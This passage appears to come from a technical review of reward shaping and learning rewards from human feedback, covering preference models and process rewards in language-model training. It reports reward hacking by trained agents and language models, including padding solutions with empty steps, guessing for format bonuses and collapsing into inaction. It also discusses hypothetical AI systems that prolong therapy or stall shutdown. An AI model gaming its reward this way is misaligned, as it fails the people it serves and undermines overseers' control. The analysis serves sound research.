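| Policy shaping | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Added to the reward | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Added only when choosing actions | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Policy shaping was clearly better with the perfect trainer, but not with the imperfect one in Pac-Man. Adding feedback to the reward worked poorly in Frogger partly because the researchers had to keep the value of each piece of praise small. Larger values sent the agent into endless loops when feedback was rare or wrong. In Pac-Man the agent also moved back and forth between neighbouring squares, but only until the ghost chased it away.

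The other two methods had several settings that depended on the game, and these methods barely helped in a larger version of Frogger without retuning. Policy shaping needs only an estimate of C, how often the trainer is right. When the trainer was right 80% of the time, an estimate of 55% wasted most of the feedback. An estimate of 100% did no harm in these tests, although the researchers warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy when feedback is rare.

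A more serious weakness is the assumption that the trainer's errors are independent. A trainer who wrongly believes that the robot should step back from cell 3 will give the same wrong answer every time. With C = 0.8, after ten such answers the formula puts the probability that stepping back is wrong at less than one in a million. Inverse reward design had the same difficulty with designers' systematic errors. The simulated trainer made only random errors, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when a trainer is consistently wrong.

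### Do people reinforce or communicate?

The best way to interpret feedback depends on what people are doing when they give it. If they are reinforcing, they are trying to reward good behaviour, and the learner should collect as much reward as it can. If they are communicating, the learner should work out what they mean. Ho, Littman and colleagues put this question in the title of a 2015 paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments: Reinforcement or Communication?* MacGlashan and colleagues cite it as evidence that treating feedback as a reward often creates positive loops, and that trainers give less feedback as training goes on. Shah and colleagues cite 2019 work by Ho and others as evidence that people don't typically report the immediate reward of each step.

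Neither the loops nor the decline in feedback settles the question. The loops show that people are poor at designing rewards, but that could be true even when they are trying to reinforce behavior. Trainers may give less feedback because the learner needs less, or because they are tired.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues designed a sharper test. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without walking on green ones. After every step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise). In the first two rounds, some trainers saw their dog walk straight across the green squares, others saw it avoid them but take a detour, and the rest saw it take the shortest correct route. In the third and last round, all the dogs took the same detour.

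The three groups gave different feedback on the first step of the last round, though they should have agreed if people score actions by a fixed standard.

| Earlier behaviour of the dog | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the detour | 9.8 | 24 |
| The same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Better than the detour | −10.8 | −18 |

People whose dog had improved praised the same step that the other two groups punished, and the difference from each of those groups was statistically significant. This is evidence against treating feedback as a fixed reward or, as TAMER does, as a fixed judgement. It is also evidence against policy shaping, which assumes that the trainer has one right answer for each state.

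The experiment supports COACH less closely than it might seem to. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, so the middle group should have given no feedback on average. Instead, its feedback was the most negative of the three, though not significantly lower than the third group's. This is possibly because the researchers had programmed the dogs in advance, so these trainers had watched their dog ignore two rounds of correction. People who use feedback to communicate might well make it harsher after being ignored, but the advantage formula doesn't account for that.

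Knox and Stone's trainers give some further support to the communicative view. Some described rewarding each move that matched what they wanted and punishing the rest. Such feedback conveys a policy but no information about how much the goal is worth.

### Expecting a teacher who isn't there

If people are trying to communicate, a learner could assume that they choose their signals to be as informative as possible, which would let it learn more from each one. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied the risk of that assumption with demonstrations, but a learner interpreting praise must also choose whether to make it.

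In the main example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. If grass is fine, a *literal* person, who is just going about their business, walks on it half the time and takes the pavement the other half. A *pedagogic* person, who wants to teach the robot, always walks on the grass if it is fine. Suppose the robot initially gives a probability of 1/2 that grass is fine. After seeing the person take the pavement, it lowers this to 1/3 if it assumes the person is literal, and to zero if it assumes the person is pedagogic. If grass is fine and the person was in fact literal, the robot that assumed a pedagogic person is now certain of something false, while the robot that assumed a literal person is only somewhat misled.

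Milli and Dragan proved that this asymmetry holds for every task in which the person and the robot share the same goal. Their ranking of the four combinations, from best to worst, is

1. a pedagogic person with a robot that expects teaching
2. a pedagogic person with a literal robot
3. a literal person with a literal robot
4. a literal person with a robot that expects teaching

The ranking allows ties. Each robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it expects, so the first combination is at least as good as the second, and the third is at least as good as the fourth. A pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, so the second is at least as good as the third. A robot that is wrong about the person therefore does at least as well by being too literal as it would by making the opposite mistake.

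They then used data from 60 people in an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues. The participants moved through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours, each of which was either safe or took away 2 points per step. A robot watching them had to work out which of the eight possible combinations was true. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would see their route, and they also received the points the learner later earned. These participants visited more of the safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles to show that they were safe.

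As the theorem predicts, a robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with literal people than a literal robot did with people who were teaching. But contrary to the theorem, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the robot that expected teaching when people were teaching. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safe conclusion is that expecting teaching brought no measurable benefit even when people taught.

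The result is surprising because the model of teaching came from earlier research and fitted the data fairly well. Part of the explanation is that the teaching model described only 70% of the participants in the teaching group better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mix of people, the robot that expected teaching dropped to 90% accuracy but still beat the literal robot, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

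A model that predicts people's actions more accurately would not necessarily be better for inferring what they want. Milli and Dragan give a small example in which the more accurate model is worse for this purpose. Its advantage comes from predicting an action that already identifies the person's aim, and it is less accurate about the one ambiguous action, where the robot needs the model to infer that aim.

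The same caution applies to a trainer's silence. A learner that assumes careful teaching may take silence after a step as a hint that the step was wrong, even if the trainer had only looked away. COACH leaves the policy unchanged when the trainer is silent, which gives up some information but avoids the worst mistake, treating inattention as criticism.

### What else the person could have done

Interpreting a signal also depends on what the person could have chosen instead. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020), a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

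The robot's reasoning follows a standard formula. It assumes that a person with reward function R chooses option c with probability

exp(β × R(c)) / (sum of exp(β × R(c′)) over all available options c′)

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The sum depends on which options the robot believes were available, and a mistake there can reverse the conclusion.

Suppose a person can show a robot only two routes, one crossing five squares of lava and the other crossing four, and picks the second. The robot initially thinks it equally likely that each lava square is worth −1 or +1 to the person. Let β be 1. If the robot knows about both routes, it becomes 73% sure that the person dislikes lava. If it wrongly believes that the alternative crossed only one lava square, it becomes 95% sure that the person *likes* lava, because the person seems to have chosen the route with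 more of it.

Freedman and colleagues measured how often this matters by simulating people on small grids with lava. They grouped the errors by how the robot's list of options overlapped with the person's real options, and ran 24 tests for each group. The median loss was zero in every group, so a wrong list often made no difference. The large losses occurred in the group that includes the lava example, where the robot's list omitted some of the person's real options and included a better one that the person did not have. The average loss in that group was 2.1 and the worst was 24.7, while the worst loss in the two most similar groups was 1.6.

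They suggest that a robot should assume too many options rather than too few, since this makes the disastrous overlap less likely. Their own test of a realistic human bias shows the limits of that advice. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so overlooked one that avoided the lava altogether. The robot's list included that route and every route the person considered, but the robot still inferred a badly wrong reward.

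## Rewarding means as if they were ends

A person who chooses vegetables over ice cream may prefer the taste, or may dislike it but want to stay healthy. An assistant that learns from this choice should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use this example to introduce terminal and instrumental goals. A *terminal goal* is something a person wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something they want because it leads to something else.

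Designers who give bonuses for progress are rewarding instrumental goals. Marklund and colleagues show that this can produce the worst possible behaviour even when the bonus matches the real value of each state, and that mixing a little of that value into the reward is sometimes enough. Their result counts against a hopeful argument for such bonuses. People think highly of a state such as "holding the key" because good things usually follow from it, so an agent rewarded in such states should work through the task much as a person would, and learn faster because the feedback comes sooner. The corridor robot that hovered next to its dock doesn't quite refute this argument, because its flat bonus only crudely reflected the real value of each state.

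### Mixing reward with value

Marklund and colleagues consider tasks that never end and judge a policy by its average true reward per step. The value of a state is then the total reward, measured relative to the long-run average, that the agent will collect if it starts there and follows the best policy. A state can have a low reward but a high value, as a dentist's chair does for somebody with toothache.

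The *proxy reward* is the reward function the agent actually learns from. It conflates reward and value if

c × proxy reward + k = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The number β is the *degree of conflation*. At β = 1, the proxy pays for value alone. The numbers c and k only rescale the proxy, which does not affect the ranking of policies in a task without an end.

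### A robot on a ladder

The paper's main example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". We can picture it as a robot that picks fruit from a single tree, with one time step per day. The paper doesn't fix the reward for the fruit or the daily chance of getting onto the ladder, so we use 20 and 0.01 here.

| State | True reward | Next state after "move" | Next state after "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
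| Ground | 0 | Ladder with probability 0.01, otherwise ground | Ground |
| Ladder | −1 | Fruit | Ladder |
| Fruit | 20 | Ground | Ground |

A robot that always moves spends an average of 100 days on the ground, one on the ladder and one picking fruit. It collects a reward of 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 days, or about 0.19 a day, which is the best possible average.

Now let the proxy pay 1 on the ladder instead of −1, and leave the other two rewards alone.

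| Policy | True reward per day | Proxy reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stay on the ground | 0 | 0 |
| Climb the ladder and stay there | −1 | 1 |

The best policy under the proxy reward is to climb the ladder and never come down. Picking the fruit gives 20 times as much proxy reward as a day on the ladder, but it also sends the robot back to the ground for about 100 days. The policy's average true reward is −1, the lowest possible in this task because no state has a lower one.

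We can calculate this proxy's degree of conflation, β, from the values of the ladder and the fruit. Being on the ladder rather than the ground saves an average wait of 100 days, and each day is worth 0.186 to a robot that follows the best policy, so the ladder's value is 18.6 above the ground's. The fruit's value is 19.8 above the ground's. A mixture of 90% true reward and 10% value gives the ladder a reward of about 1 and the fruit about 20, so β is about 0.1.

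A smaller error would have done no harm. If the reward for the fruit is still 20, staying on the ladder becomes the best policy once its reward exceeds about 0.2, which corresponds to a β of about 0.06. With a fruit reward of 2,000, a β of about 0.01 would be enough.

Under the general theorem, the proxy's best policy earns −1 for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, if the fruit is valuable enough and the chance of reaching the ladder is low enough. In an extended version from 2025, Marklund and colleagues prove this for a chance below β/3 and a reward for the fruit above 9/β². These conditions are stricter than necessary. For β = 0.1, they require a reward above 900, although 20 was enough here.

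The theorem shows that for any degree of conflation, however small, there is a version of the example in which that degree is disastrous. A designer with a particular task still has some margin for error, but needs to know the task well to work out how much.

The result also depends on the agent being far-sighted, since an average over an endless run counts rewards equally no matter when they arrive. If the fruit robot discounted later rewards at γ = 0.9, staying on the ladder would return 10 under the proxy, while moving on would return at least 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so the robot would pick the fruit. The best policy under the proxy changes only when γ reaches about 0.96. Far-sighted learners also did worse when Knox and Stone's trainers praised them too freely.

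### Which tasks are at risk

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make a task sensitive to conflation:

- some states have a high reward but the agent can't visit them often
- some states have a high value, and the agent can visit them often, but their rewards are well below average

The fruit has the first property and the ladder has the second. If a new fruit ripened at once, the robot would always get from the ground to the ladder in a day. A round trip would then take three days and earn 7 a day under the proxy, so the robot would have no reason to stay on the ladder. Knox and Stone's practice of returning their robot to the start had a similar effect.

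Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state example and leave a general version for later work. They concede that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The two properties are therefore a well-motivated guess about where to expect trouble, and designers can't apply them as a test.

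Their evidence from trained agents comes mainly from video games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key, and completing the level ends the game. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, an agent moved left and right below the window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch the suspect.

These agents come from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), but the experiment's design makes them less direct evidence. The researchers froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. Persistent exploitation appeared only with these frozen models. When an annotator kept comparing new clips during training, the exploitation did not persist, because the annotator could mark the useless behaviour as soon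 as it became common.

The frozen models also probably came from runs in which a program, not a person, compared the clips using the game's score. If so, the bonus on the ladder did not come from anyone's expectation of later reward. A clip in which the agent takes the key is likely to show the ladder too, so the network may have assigned the key's reward to the ladder. The ladder incident shows that an agent can get stuck on a rewarded means, but it is weak evidence about what people's choices reflect.

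Marklund and colleagues add two hypothetical cases. In one, an AI therapist treats patients with obsessive compulsive disorder, who might wash their hands repeatedly. The therapist first asks a patient to hold off for a minute, then for longer periods. If the learned reward gives credit for the short abstentions, and a cured patient no longer needs the therapist, the best policy under that reward may be to ask for short abstentions forever. A sensible provider would notice and correct this, but the next rewarded means might need another correction.

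The other case concerns switching an AI system off. The usual worry is that a system will resist because it can't achieve its goals once it is off. Conflation could also keep a system from shutting down, even when the person's goal is for it to do so. If the proxy rewards steps towards shutting down, the system may get the most reward by taking such steps indefinitely without finishing. Both cases have the same structure as the fruit example, though no experiment has tested either.

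### How choices between clips reveal value

Designers often learn a reward function from people's choices because writing one by hand is difficult. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which they preferred. They used the answers to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. People only compared finished clips, rather than praising or scolding the agent as it acted.

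The learner needs a model of how people choose. The standard one is the *partial-return model*, which assumes that people look only at the rewards inside each clip:

probability of choosing clip A = σ(sum of rewards in A − sum of rewards in B)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The program then adjusts its reward function until the predicted choices match the real ones.

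When people choose between clips, they probably also consider what is likely to happen next. Someone who wants a chess program only to win will still prefer a clip in which it captures the opponent's queen, because they expect the capture to help it win. The partial-return model leaves out this foresight, so the learner rewards the capture itself, which Sutton and Barto warn designers against doing.

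Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the rewards in the clip plus the value they attach to its last state. Marklund and colleagues ask what a learner will infer if people choose this way but the learner assumes they choose by partial return. For example, suppose two clips of one move each start in the same state s and lead to states x and y. Here r is the true reward, V is the value and R is the reward function that the learner fits.

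difference for the person: [r(s) + V(x)] − [r(s) + V(y)] = V(x) − V(y)

difference for the learner: [R(s) + R(x)] − [R(s) + R(y)] = R(x) − R(y)

To predict the person's choices correctly, the learner has to make these two differences equal. If it has unlimited data and the comparisons link all the states, R must equal V plus a constant, so the learner recovers the value rather than the true reward.

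For the fruit robot, the learned rewards are 0 on the ground, 18.6 on the ladder and 19.8 for the fruit. Staying on the ladder earns 18.6 a day, while always moving earns 0.38. The proof shows that with a daily chance of 0.01, this failure occurs whenever the fruit is worth more than about 1.01. Since the climb carries a penalty of 1, that covers nearly every case in which the fruit is worth picking. The person in this example understands the task correctly and has perfectly accurate values.

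In practice, people usually compare longer clips, which contain more of the true reward. Marklund and colleagues say that the learner then recovers a blend of reward and value and that this still leads to severe misalignment, but their theorem about learned rewards covers only single moves.

Ibarz and colleagues provide evidence that people reward promising behaviour. They hired contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning to compare clips of about 1.7 seconds and told them to judge only the outcomes they could see. The contractors still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Their preference created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and useless behaviour. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, agents trained on human choices did clearly worse than agents trained on a program's choices.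 In Beamrider they did better, probably because the same preference helped.

### Choices that reflect regret

People may also compare a clip with what the agent could have done. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose a *regret model*, in which people prefer the clip that falls less far short of the best behaviour. When moves have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is

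regret = V(first state) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(last state)]

Suppose every move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. In one clip the agent takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each equally often. The regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that people will usually choose the first clip.

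The two models can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In another, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because only the scrape has incurred a penalty so far, but it also has the higher regret.

Knox and colleagues tested the models with a game in which a delivery van earns 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. They taught people the rules and rewards, asked them to compare clips, and excluded anyone who had misunderstood the task. This left 1,812 choices from 50 people. Even when the difference in partial return was the same, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's situation more.

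The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the option a person chose, compared with 54% for the partial-return model and 50% for guessing. The regret model still leaves most of the variation in people's choices unexplained. Both models produced vans that behaved near-optimally when they learned from large sets of choices, and the regret model did so more often with small sets.

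The partial-return model has another weakness in tasks that can end early. Adding a constant to every reward changes the sums for two clips of equal length by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which clip the model predicts a person will choose. But if the penalty of 1 per move becomes a reward of 1 per move, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. A learner that assumes partial returns can't tell from choices between clips of equal length which of these two tasks the person has in mind.

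### Paying for value once or every day

A value function that ruins the fruit task when used directly as a reward does no harm when used as a potential. A potential-based reward equals the change in value from one state to the next. The fruit robot gains 18.6 when it gets onto the ladder and 1.2 when it reaches the fruit, then loses 19.8 when it returns to the ground. These rewards sum to zero over a full round trip, and the robot also gains nothing by standing still.

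| Policy | Value paid as the reward, per day | True reward plus value as a potential, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Stay on the ground | 0 | 0 |
| Climb the ladder and stay there | 18.6 | −1 |

The robot receives 18.6 every day it stays on the ladder if value is used as the reward, but only once, for arriving, if value is used as a potential.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that when the potential is the true value function, the shaped reward for each action becomes its *optimal advantage*, which is the action's value minus that of the best action. In the five-cell corridor at γ = 0.9, where a robot has to dock, each step forward earns 0, and stepping back from the cell beside the dock earns 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. Because the best action in every cell earns 0 and every other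 action earns less, even a robot that looks only one step ahead will dock.

If people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by partial return, the learner recovers advantages, because regret is the sum of the advantages in a clip with the sign reversed. Using an exactly learned advantage function as a reward preserves the best policies, so Knox and colleagues reach a milder conclusion than Marklund and colleagues about much the same mistake.

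The two conclusions are compatible. When two clips start in the same state and moves have deterministic outcomes, the bootstrapped return and the regret model predict the same choices, provided the person's values are correct. Choices between single moves from one state show how much better one action is than another, but they don't determine the overall level of scores in that state. A function that can score only the state reached, as in Marklund and colleagues' proof, rewards the agent for being in valuable states. A function that scores actions can instead give the best action in each state a score of 0, which is safe. The regret model determines the level of scores in each state by also comparing clips that start in different states.

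In practice, the learned levels are slightly wrong. Suppose a learner adds 0.2 to every correct advantage in the corridor. Its predictions about clips of equal length do not change. But stepping back from the last cell now earns 0.01 and stepping forward again earns 0.2, so hovering forever returns 1.0, while docking returns 0.2. An error in the other direction can make every extra step reduce the return, which gives the agent a reason to end the run by any available route.

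Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 training runs on very small grids, using simulated people who chose by regret. One method treated the learned function as a reward and planned ahead, and the other took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two methods differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which method would do better from whether the most rewarding loop had a positive or negative total and whether the agent ought to finish the task. In the other two runs, both methods did nearly as well as possible.

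Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem with levels, since adding 0.2 to every score doesn't change which is highest. It also needs no further training. Knox and colleagues recommend it when choices reflect regret, although they also found that, in 100 larger grids, Q-learning needed less experience when rewarded with a learned advantage function than with the true reward. The learned function therefore had good efficacy, but its specification depended on small errors that the data could not correct.

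### Separating what people want from what they believe

Even exact advantages depend on what the person believes about the task. Marklund and Van Roy describe a robot near the left edge of a grid, with treasure to the right. A person who wrongly thinks the left edge connects to the right edge will prefer a clip in which the robot goes left. A robot that takes the highest-scoring action will then push against the edge. If the robot instead knows the real layout and assumes the person does too, it will infer that something on the left is rewarding.

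They solve this by fitting two functions to the choices at once, a reward function for what happens in the clip and a value function for its last state. The value function captures the person's beliefs about what comes next, including mistaken ones. In a test on a 5-by-5 grid, two simulated people both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed the robot could pass through the outer walls and reappear on the other side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both.

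Reducing the error to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, took about 15,000 comparisons for a task with 25 squares. Ibarz and colleagues used at most 6,800 comparisons for an entire video game. Learning was even slower when the simulated person's values were large compared with the rewards, which is likely when the reward comes late. It was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because the value term then cancels out.

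The simulated people also chose exactly as the model assumes. If people choose by partial return, the method still works, because it can set every value to zero. If they choose by regret and have wrong beliefs about the task, the method fails, as the other methods do.

A designer could train the agent on the learned reward and add the fitted value function as a shaping potential. The person's beliefs about how to do the task would then guide the agent without becoming part of the task. Marklund and Van Roy don't test this combination.

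## Shaping rewards in the training of language models

Developers who use reinforcement learning to train language models can reward the end, which is a right answer, or the means, which are good steps towards it. Take a short problem: pens come in packs of three for £2, so how much do 12 pens cost? A model might write:

1. Twelve pens make four packs.
2. Four packs at £2 each cost £8.
3. The answer is £8.

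An *outcome reward* checks only the final answer, giving 1 for £8 and 0 for anything else. A *process reward* scores each step, usually with a second network, called a process reward model, trained to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. If the model had written "four packs cost £6", the process reward could give that step a low score, while the outcome reward would treat all three steps as equally bad.

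The outcome reward comes closer to "what, not how", but it ignores the method altogether. Physics and mathematics exams give marks for working because a student can guess the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that outcome rewards encourage models to guess an answer and check it, since a model that searches for the answer earns the same reward as one that derives it, but the paper did not test this with a training experiment.

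### How step scores pay for padding

Adding up step scores, the obvious way to use them, rewards a model for repeating correct steps. If each correct step in the pen problem scores 0.9 and a right answer scores 5, writing "twelve pens make four packs" six more times adds 5.4, more than the right answer adds.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on mathematics with a weight of 1 on step scores and 5 on a right answer. The model learned to pad its solutions with steps of a single word or an emoji. The process reward model gave some of these steps only 0.12 to 0.20, but with no penalty for extra steps, any positive score increased the return. One padded solution had a return of 146. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the test problems. Training on the outcome reward raised this to 30.6%, while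 adding the step scores lowered it to 11.2% after one pass through the data.

A designer can instead reward the *change* in the estimated chance of success. Suppose the estimate for the pen problem is 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after the first step and 0.9 after the second, and is set to zero at the end, as potential-based shaping requires. Training of this kind usually has no discounting, so the rewards for the three steps are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.9. Adding 1 for the right answer gives a total of 0.5. A repeated step leaves the estimate at 0.9 and gets no reward. If the second step is wrong and the estimate falls to 0.1, the rewards are 0.2, −0.6 and −0.1, for a total of −0.5. The total for the right solution is still exactly 1 higher than for the wrong one, as it was under the outcome reward.

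Gao and colleagues' own repair also uses differences, but in the other direction. Each step's reward is its score minus the next step's score, so the total for a solution is the first step's score plus the reward for a right answer, however many steps there are. From any later step onward, the remaining total is that step's score plus the reward for a right answer. As with Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan's action potentials, the leftover term depends on what the learner chooses. The total reward still favors steps that score well, but it no longer favors writing more of them. This raised accuracy to 30.7%, and a version that also capped the scores reached 31.4%. The outcome reward alone had reached 30.6%, so most of the benefit came from undoing the damage.

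In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum of the step scores with the minimum, so that a solution scores only as high as its worst step and padding can't raise its score. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, partly because the process reward model scored general remarks about how to approach a problem higher than attempts at solving it. With the minimum, the model matched the accuracy of a model trained on outcomes on one test, using about 30% as many training steps.

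Training with the process reward alone broke down around step 270, when the model began to give empty replies or write "Thank you". The process reward model scored these replies highly because its score for each step did not account for whether any steps followed. Adding a reward based on the final answer for a tenth of the problems prevented this. The mixed reward also had the best average score, 53.3 against 49.3 for process rewards alone, but almost all of that difference came from one of the five tests.

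### When every attempt fails

Many developers now train with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the program compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage, meaning a reward above the average, more likely and the others less likely. An exact potential-based reward does not affect this comparison if the program scores whole attempts. All the attempts start from the same problem, so shaping adds the same amount to each, and subtracting the average removes it. Shaping can help only if the program gives credit to individual steps.

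Inexact shaping rewards are more dangerous here. If one of four attempts succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73. If all four fail but collect bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the attempt with the largest bonus has an advantage of 1.34, so a bonus of 0.03 counts about three-quarters as much as solving the problem. Making the bonuses ten times smaller doesn't change these advantages, because they are divided by the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor.

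*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) found that a shaping reward can ruin training. The models acted as agents in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where success earned a reward of 10. They also had to predict their next observation, and received a bonus of 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy from one step to the next. These bonuses could total at most 0.1 per attempt. But the training program compared the rewards of individual steps, so when all attempts at a task failed, small differences in the bonuses became large advantages.

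All eleven runs that kept this bonus and the standard GRPO formula collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting their observations perfectly and completing no tasks. They had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the bonus all led to the same result.

| Training of the mid-sized model in ALFWorld | Success near the end of training |
|---|---|
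| No bonus, standard formula | 49.5% |
| Bonus, standard formula | 1.0% |
| Bonus, groups in which every attempt failed left out | 39.6% |
| Bonus, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No bonus, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |

Most of these figures come from single runs, so the small differences mean little, but the collapse is clear. Removing the division from the update rule prevented the collapse, and the bonus then had no measurable effect. The bonus was never a true potential, because a prediction's accuracy depends on the model as well as the situation. Whether this flaw did any harm, however, depended on the update rule.

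*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that, even without a bonus, the division gives each problem a different weight, which depends on the attempts the model happened to make. The average update therefore generally no longer follows the original objective.

### Tool use and theorem proving

Two 2026 papers use potential-based shaping to explain rewards for individual steps, and both are careful about how much of its guarantee they claim. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. The model gives an answer before it uses this tool and again afterwards. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and the reward for using the tool is the second score minus the first. This reward is 2 if the tool use corrects a mistake, −2 if it introduces one and 0 if the answer stays right or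 stays wrong.

If the score of the current answer is the potential, this reward is a potential difference with no discounting. Feng and colleagues say that this does not give an "end-to-end invariance guarantee", because the program normalizes rewards by group and the answer's score only approximates the value of the model's position.

The reward also omits the first and last terms of the full formula, which would reward the model for a good first answer and subtract the potential at the end. Without them, a model that starts wrong and then corrects itself receives 2 more than one that was right all along. In principle, the model could increase its reward by reasoning badly before it uses the tool. But Feng and colleagues give this reward a weight of only 0.15, and a separate rule credits the earlier reasoning when the tool was unnecessary. Responses also became shorter during training, which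 suggests that the model wasn't adding errors for the tool to correct.

Rewarding the difference between the two scores still worked better than rewarding their sum, with average accuracy on five tests of 72.0% compared with 67.5%. When rewarded for the sum, the model learned to write its answer early in its reasoning, where it counted twice.

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses a more reliable judge. Lean is a language that lets a computer check each step, or tactic, of a proof. If the whole proof is valid, each tactic scores 1. If the proof fails, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the rest score −0.1.

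Kim and Yun's ideal potential is the probability that the model will complete the proof from its current position, which rises with each valid tactic and drops to zero at the first error. They did not estimate this probability, and describe their scores as a coarse approximation. They show that the scores along any one proof can be written as differences in a potential, but running totals make this possible for any list of numbers, including the flat bonus in the corridor. A real potential must give a position the same number in every attempt, whereas the same opening tactic scores 1 if the proof later succeeds and −0.05 if it later fails. Kim and Yun therefore say they cannot guarantee that the best policy is unchanged.

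The method helped modestly. With 64 attempts per problem, one model proved 59.2% of the theorems in a standard test, compared with 57.9% after training on outcomes alone. On a second test, both versions scored 19.0%. In one failed proof, the model wrote out nine special cases of an equation and then called a procedure that could not handle the problem. Lean checks whether a step is valid, not whether it helps complete the proof, so it reported an error only for the last step, and the nine useless steps did not receive the larger penalty.

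### Bonuses for format and length

Developers often add a bonus for formatting a response correctly, so that a program can find the answer. *FrameThinker* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by choosing which frames to look at. It dropped the formatting bonus because the model stopped fetching frames and guessed instead. Guessing reliably earned the bonus, while an attempt to fetch frames might contain a formatting error and earn nothing.

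Some made-up numbers illustrate this. Suppose a right answer and a correct format earn 1 each, and a guess is right a quarter of the time. Guessing then earns 1.25 on average. Early in training, a model that looks up the answer might format its requests correctly 60% of the time and then answer correctly 80% of the time, which earns 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08. Without the format bonus, looking it up would earn 0.48 and guessing 0.25. Once the model makes no formatting errors, looking it up earns 1.8 with the bonus, more than guessing. The bonus therefore leaves the best policy unchanged but discourages the practice the model needs to reach it.

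The wording of a format rule matters too. *Ring-Zero* (2026) compared two rules while training a model with 104 billion parameters. Under the looser rule, the model learned to add endless garbled text after its answer, and its reward stopped improving. The stricter rule, which gave credit only if the response ended after the answer, prevented this. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), a model had to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Training with a format bonus raised the share of its responses containing Python code from 35.1% to 100%, but the model did not work through the code to get its answer, and it was about as accurate as a model trained without the bonus.

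Penalizing length can teach a language model to give up on hard problems. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the developer subtracts 0.1 for every thousand tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. If the model spends 8,000 tokens on a hard problem and solves it one time in five, its average reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so it does better to give up at once. If the developer instead multiplies the reward for a right answer by a factor that shrinks with length, trying still earns something on average and giving up earns nothing. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that in training, subtracted penalties lowered the task reward at every strength tested, but a multiplicative penalty did not lower it.

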